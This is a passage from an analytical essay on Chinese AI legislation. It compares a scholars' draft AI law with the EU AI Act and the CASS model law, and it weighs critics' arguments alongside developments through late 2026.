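The EU AI Act is much stricter on such a model. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds that the Act's open-source exemption has little practical value, because it removes only some disclosure duties for general-purpose models and the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Models with systemic risk do not get even this exemption. A model this large would almost certainly exceed the computing threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would have all the duties of that category.

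The conditions that Zhang and He Jiaxin proposed in May 2025 would have made the exclusion much narrower. But five months later, she and nine co-authors published an article in *Science* about China's existing rules that described broader exemptions. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), these covered research and the release of models on platforms such as GitHub. According to Kazeeva, the article treated open models, including the most advanced ones, as presumptively exempt. That is close to the literal reading of Article 95, although a presumption leaves room for exceptions.

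### Social scoring

The EU AI Act prohibits a city from using AI to score residents on their traffic fines and online posts, then denying public housing to those with low scores. The city would be penalising people in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

The draft has no list of prohibited practices. Article 76 allows social credit scoring with AI if the aim is to improve the quality and efficiency of credit and strengthen risk management, but the scoring must not infringe people's equal access to public services or their other legitimate rights. The city's housing rule would probably violate this article. It could also violate Article 69, which allows state bodies to use an AI decision only as a reference and requires them to act proportionately.

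So the result in this case might be the same, but the draft would leave more scoring in place. The city could keep calculating the scores and use them for something less serious than housing, and residents would have to show that each use infringed a right. Enforcement against the city would also be weak. Under Article 84, a higher authority or a regulator orders a state body to correct the violation, and the officials responsible face disciplinary sanctions. Yang Jianjun, who helped write the draft, wanted the law to go further and prevent social scoring.

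The draft is similarly permissive about facial recognition. Article 74 requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict safeguards for any use of biometric data, and gives priority to other methods where they would work as well. It sets no special limits on police use of live facial recognition. The draft does prohibit some practices outright, such as using social media bots to manipulate product reviews (Article 73).

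### The updated proposal of 2025

In April 2025, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported on an updated academic proposal for a Chinese AI law. This was almost certainly version 3.0 of the CASS model law, not a revision of the scholars' draft. Yang Xingfang of *Legal Daily* (2025) reported that the CASS version had come out on 29 March, five days before MLex's article. The contents also match. MLex mentioned fair use for training open-source foundation models, which is covered by a new article in version 3.0. It also mentioned stronger safe-harbour rules, which limit the liability of generative AI providers when their services infringe someone's rights. Those rules appear in the description that accompanies Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. None of the seven scholars who wrote the scholars'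 draft is among the thirty people credited there.

Zhang's group does not appear to have published a second version, so the gaps in its treatment of open-source AI remain. The CASS team has filled some of them. According to Kazeeva, version 3.0 defines open-source AI as systems released under an open-source licence whose core elements, such as weights, are accessible, along with training data or safety documents where appropriate. Developers of open-source foundation models could train on lawfully obtained works without paying, unless the copyright owner had expressly refused. Those who give away complete AI systems could have their liability reduced or waived only if they showed that their compliance system met national standards and that they had taken suitable safety measures.

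## The critics' replies and the evidence since 2024

Only a few participants discuss Zhang's proposal by name. Wang and colleagues compare the scholars' draft with the CASS model law, and two legal scholars in Chongqing cite her as a leading supporter of a single AI statute. Most of the others address the same questions in criticising the EU AI Act or Chinese government policy, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to her proposal.

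### Critical AI as a risk tier

Outside readers have seen tiers in the scholars' draft. Twelve days after its launch, MLex's *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024) described "a tiered regulatory framework to target high-risk systems". Wang and colleagues also call the draft tiered. They read it as having two special groups, critical AI and AI for particular fields such as healthcare and self-driving cars.

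The contents of the draft's critical AI category support this description. The category combines systems that the EU AI Act divides between its high-risk tier and its rules for general-purpose models. Annex III of the Act, like the draft, covers critical infrastructure and many uses that affect personal rights, and the large foundation models in Zhang's category roughly correspond to the EU's models with systemic risk.

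Cheng Ying, one of the co-drafters, came close to conceding the point in May 2024. In the Beihang collection, Cheng wanted China to define a high-risk class of its own, based on where companies use the AI, how capable it is and how many people use it.

The drafters could reply that critical AI needs no official approval, but neither do most of the EU's high-risk uses. According to the East China University report, providers of Annex III systems generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and only some biometric systems need to be assessed by an outside body. A European company can therefore sell its recruitment software without official approval.

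The timing does differ, because the European company must finish its documentation and register before the sale, while the main extra duties for critical AI begin once a regulator has designated the product. This could save a start-up months of work on a product that nobody ends up buying. The draft still has a high-risk class, though the later start is a reason to prefer its version.

### Flexible grades or a negative list

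Zhou Hui of CASS presented version 2.0 of the CASS model law in the same collection as Zhang's essay, without criticising her draft by name. Both started from the speed at which AI changes, but Zhou reached a different conclusion about grading. Zhou argued that when standards are unclear, companies cannot plan their business and their compliance costs rise. The CASS group therefore proposed a negative list.

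The regulator would publish a list of AI products and services, and a company would need a permit before developing or providing anything on it. Version 1.0, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), sets out the procedure. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must also have specialists in safety and human supervision, a quality management system and emergency measures, and submit a security assessment. The regulator checks the application within 10 working days and decides within 45 days of accepting it, or 55 if it extends the deadline.

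A permit covers a stated scope and period. If an upgrade or a new group of users changes the risk, the company must apply again. The regulator can suspend the permit after a major security incident or repeated smaller ones, and revoke it if the problems continue.

Version 1.0 required filing, which means registering with the regulator, for everything not on the list. Under version 2.0, as Zhou describes it, providers not on the list would file only if they have enough users, and companies that only do research and development wouldn't file at all. General duties such as ethics and security reviews would still apply.

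| | EU high-risk tier | Critical AI | Negative list (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI enters the class | Product safety law or a use named in Annex III | A regulator applies a general definition | The regulator puts it on the list |
| Before release | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | The company's own risk assessment | A government permit, needed even for development |
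| AI outside the class | Disclosure for some uses, very little for the rest | Risk assessment and other general duties | General duties, and filing above a certain number of users |

Once the list exists, a company can look up its product, which is a real advantage over a definition that mentions "a significant impact" on personal rights. But Article 23 of version 1.0 requires the regulator to write the list, and to update it periodically, based on AI's importance to the economy and society and the harm that attacks or misuse could cause. Zhang's Article 61 uses nearly the same criteria. Until the regulator publishes its list, a company knows little more under the CASS proposal than under hers.

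Mistakes would also have worse consequences under the negative list. A company that develops a listed product without a permit breaks the law, whereas the scholars' draft gives the developer of critical AI seven working days to register after the regulator's notice. This is probably the drafters' best answer to Zhou, because companies can tolerate some uncertainty about their grade if a wrong guess has mild consequences.

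China's experience nevertheless partly supports Zhou. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local AI laws in 2022 that required prior assessment of high-risk AI. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang observes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that neither city explained how to classify AI.

The Chongqing scholars Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, found a similar problem in the national rules on algorithms. Regulators had set up filing, risk assessments and audits, but without clear standards the grading risked becoming a formality. Yet they want grades to be flexible, based on factors such as the number of people exposed, the maturity of the technology and the probability of accidents. Self-driving cars could begin as high-risk and move to a lower grade as they improve. Zhang Linghan could accept all of this, and her draft allows for such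 standards but does not include them.

### One law or many

Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University rejects the EU's attempt to regulate AI risk uniformly. Ding's article, *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), appeared two issues after Zhang's in the same law journal.

Ding accepts that the EU had reasons to distinguish product risks from risks to fundamental rights, but finds that combining them creates tension. For example, engineers can test how often a surgical robot injures patients but have no comparable test for a loss of dignity. Ding also considers the four risk levels unscientific and rigid, and the Act's treatment of large models unreasonable.

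Ding wants China to regulate AI by context, using each industry's laws and existing legal relationships. The rules would apply mainly to those who use AI and to the products that contain it. Developers of the underlying systems would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. For harms caused by companies, Ding would rely on tort law, which lets people sue for compensation after the damage is done.

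Ding's criticism of the EU also applies to the scholars' draft, which requires every developer to assess its products, whatever the industry. According to Xu and Zhang Limei, Ding wants rules for sectors and contexts first and a unified law later, while Zhang Linghan wants a unified law to provide the framework.

Xu and Zhang Limei also explain why the EU's choice might not suit China well. The European Commission considered a sector-by-sector approach before it proposed the AI Act. It chose a single law partly because 27 member states might otherwise pass conflicting ones. China has a national legislature and can issue separate rules for each use of AI without splitting its market. This is a better argument against copying the EU than Zhang Linghan's point about language, but it also weakens the case for her own statute.

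They are less convincing when they worry that the EU's ban on manipulative AI could cover personalised recommendations on the video app Douyin or the shopping site Taobao. The ban applies only to techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and ordinary recommendations would rarely meet that test.

Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, doubts that risk management is the natural basis for an AI law. Risks are hard to assess and classify, and Lin thinks managing them still allows some damage. Lin would give scientists more freedom, encourage them to build ethics into their research, and give the public new rights that courts could adapt to each use of AI. The scholars' draft already includes some rights of this kind, so Lin's proposal overlaps with it more than Ding's does.

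Tort law alone is a weak remedy for a rejected job applicant, who may never learn that software made the decision and would struggle to prove a fault in it. The scholars' draft makes the provider of critical AI prove that it was not at fault. Lawmakers then have to define which AI counts as critical, so even a system built on compensation may need some grading of AI.

In another reply, Zheng Zhifeng, a co-drafter, writes that no AI law can solve every problem, since even China's Civil Code left much open, and that the statute should refer to other laws on particular applications. Such a law would give Ding most of the contextual rules he wants, but he and Zheng would still disagree about whether the statute or those rules should come first.

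On that question, the legislator Zhou Guangquan was closer to Ding. Zhou, then vice chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in 2025 that he saw no urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex. The committee reviews bills before the legislature votes, so his opinion carried more weight than a professor's. He was also reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, which supports Zhang's objection, but he did not share her wish in 2024 for an early statute.

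### Lenient rules and late responses

Angela Zhang's warning is about the government's policy. She wrote in early 2024, apparently before the scholars' draft came out, and the only proposed AI law she discusses is the CASS one. She argues that China's AI rules look strict but are lenient in practice. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little incentive to restrain them. By late 2023, lawyers were telling her that many companies no longer needed a licence and only had to register their security assessments.

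She expects this leniency to create "regulatory lags", in which regulators act only after a problem has grown. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt services offered to businesses and tools that companies use internally. The required security assessments focus on content the government wants to control, and ethics reviews depend largely on institutions policing themselves. Beijing can act forcefully once it recognises a crisis, but by then the damage may be expensive or impossible to reverse. She cites its handling of Covid-19 and the 2021 energy crisis, and fears that AI could follow the same pattern and cause accidents or even disasters.

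The scholars' draft would close some of these gaps. Its risk assessments apply to products for businesses as well as the public, and they cover bias and safeguards as well as content. Zhang Linghan could also point to her plans for monitoring, early warnings and emergency drills, which are meant to shorten the delay Angela Zhang describes. This answer is weakest on open-source AI, which Article 95 may exclude from the law altogether.

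Angela Zhang also accepts part of the case for light rules. She thinks leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, though the advantage could shrink as they expand abroad and have to follow foreign rules. She compared legal burdens but did not measure how much faster companies develop AI under light rules, so her evidence supports Zhang Linghan's premise only modestly.

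### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 29 June 2026, the Council approved a delay to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and greater legal certainty. It cites Enrico Letta's and Mario Draghi's reports on Europe's economy, and a 2024 call by European leaders to reduce administrative burdens.

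There was also a practical reason, as the technical standards and guidance that would tell companies how to comply were late. The Commission had proposed to start the duties when they were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months. According to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when the rules began.

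This partly supports Zhang's objection. European governments now treat the burden of their own digital rules as an economic problem, and the EU passed detailed duties before it could explain how to meet them. But the delay does not show that risk tiers were a mistake. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Act's risk-based structure remains in place. Parliament and the Council also resisted proposals to loosen the registration duty and the limits on using sensitive data.

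The amendment lends a little more support to Ding's argument for sector rules. It moves AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope to the machinery rules. The EU can also limit the Act's application where laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices already contain similar requirements.

Zhang fears that duties like the EU's would slow Chinese companies. The delay means that nobody can measure the full effect of the high-risk duties in Europe until 2028 at the earliest, because they have not yet applied to anyone. Companies have spent money preparing for them, but this spending does not show how the rules will work once regulators enforce them.

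### China's draft grading standard

On 15 July 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft national standard for grading AI applications. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, describes a two-step method. A developer or operator first classifies the application by where people use it, what task it performs and how capable and autonomous it is, then grades it by the probability and severity of harm.

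The five risk levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, human cognition and ethics. The overall grade is the strictest level that applies. For example, if a recruitment tool posed a low risk to computer systems but a relatively serious ethical risk, its overall grade would be relatively serious.

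The method is closer to the EU's thinking than Zhang's draft was. The EU defines risk by probability and severity. Article 61 of Zhang's draft includes importance to the economy, which is not among the grading criteria that China Briefing describes. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that grading by risk is foreign to Chinese regulation.

But the standard also puts the details where Zhang wanted them, in a technical document that regulators can revise without changing a statute. It would be voluntary, and its grades would not themselves impose duties, although regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. China Briefing expects that stricter filing or licensing rules could later apply to the higher grades. Such rules would give China something very like risk tiers.

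For Zhou Hui, the draft partly solves the problem of unclear standards without a permit system. It also partly answers Angela Zhang's complaint that Chinese assessments concentrate on content, since three of the five groups of risks concern physical, cognitive and ethical harm. However, companies would grade themselves, and they may not do so honestly.

### The comprehensive law since 2024

China's cabinet, the State Council, was keener on an AI law than the legislature from the beginning. It listed a draft in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but Xu and Zhang Limei note that the legislature's five-year plan of September 2023 did not mention one. The legislature's annual plan for 2024 included only preparatory work on projects for AI's "healthy development", according to Wang and colleagues. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer included the draft.

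Since then the legislature has mostly added AI to other laws. In August 2026 it reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). In 2025 Zhang had suggested amending that law to cover assisted driving. The revision fits her suggestion, but it also fits Ding's preference for sector rules and does little to advance the full statute Zhang proposed in 2024.

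Many Chinese scholars now favour sector rules first and a comprehensive law later. Interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University support passing the comprehensive law "once the necessary conditions are in place". Their priorities for the next three to five years include rules on data and liability, and a higher legal rank for the existing rules on algorithms. CASS had led the first proposal for a comprehensive law.

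The government's promises on AI legislation became more definite in autumn 2026. At the legislature's annual session earlier that year, the justice minister, He Rong, had promised only to speed up research on AI legislation. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, as Qin Jianxing of Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*.

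This is the best evidence so far for Zhang's view that a general law would follow the smaller rules. It is weaker evidence for her draft. Wang gave no date and did not say how the law would grade AI, and the planning agency cannot pass laws. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted several laws. *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (People's Daily, 2026) mentions no AI bill among them.

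The government does not appear to have published an official draft. Academics are still competing to influence one, and Zhejiang University released its own proposal in October 2026. Zhang's group may have had an early advantage, since MLex reported in 2024 that the government had prompted the group to write its draft. But a government office also requested the 2005 draft on personal data, and little of that draft survived.

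The content of the law may depend partly on how worried China's leaders become about the most capable models. If they came to share Angela Zhang's fear of disasters, the parts of the scholars' draft that regulate foundation models and general AI regardless of how they are used would become more attractive to them. Zhang Linghan's more recent preference for rules about "concrete and observable risks" would then be harder to defend.
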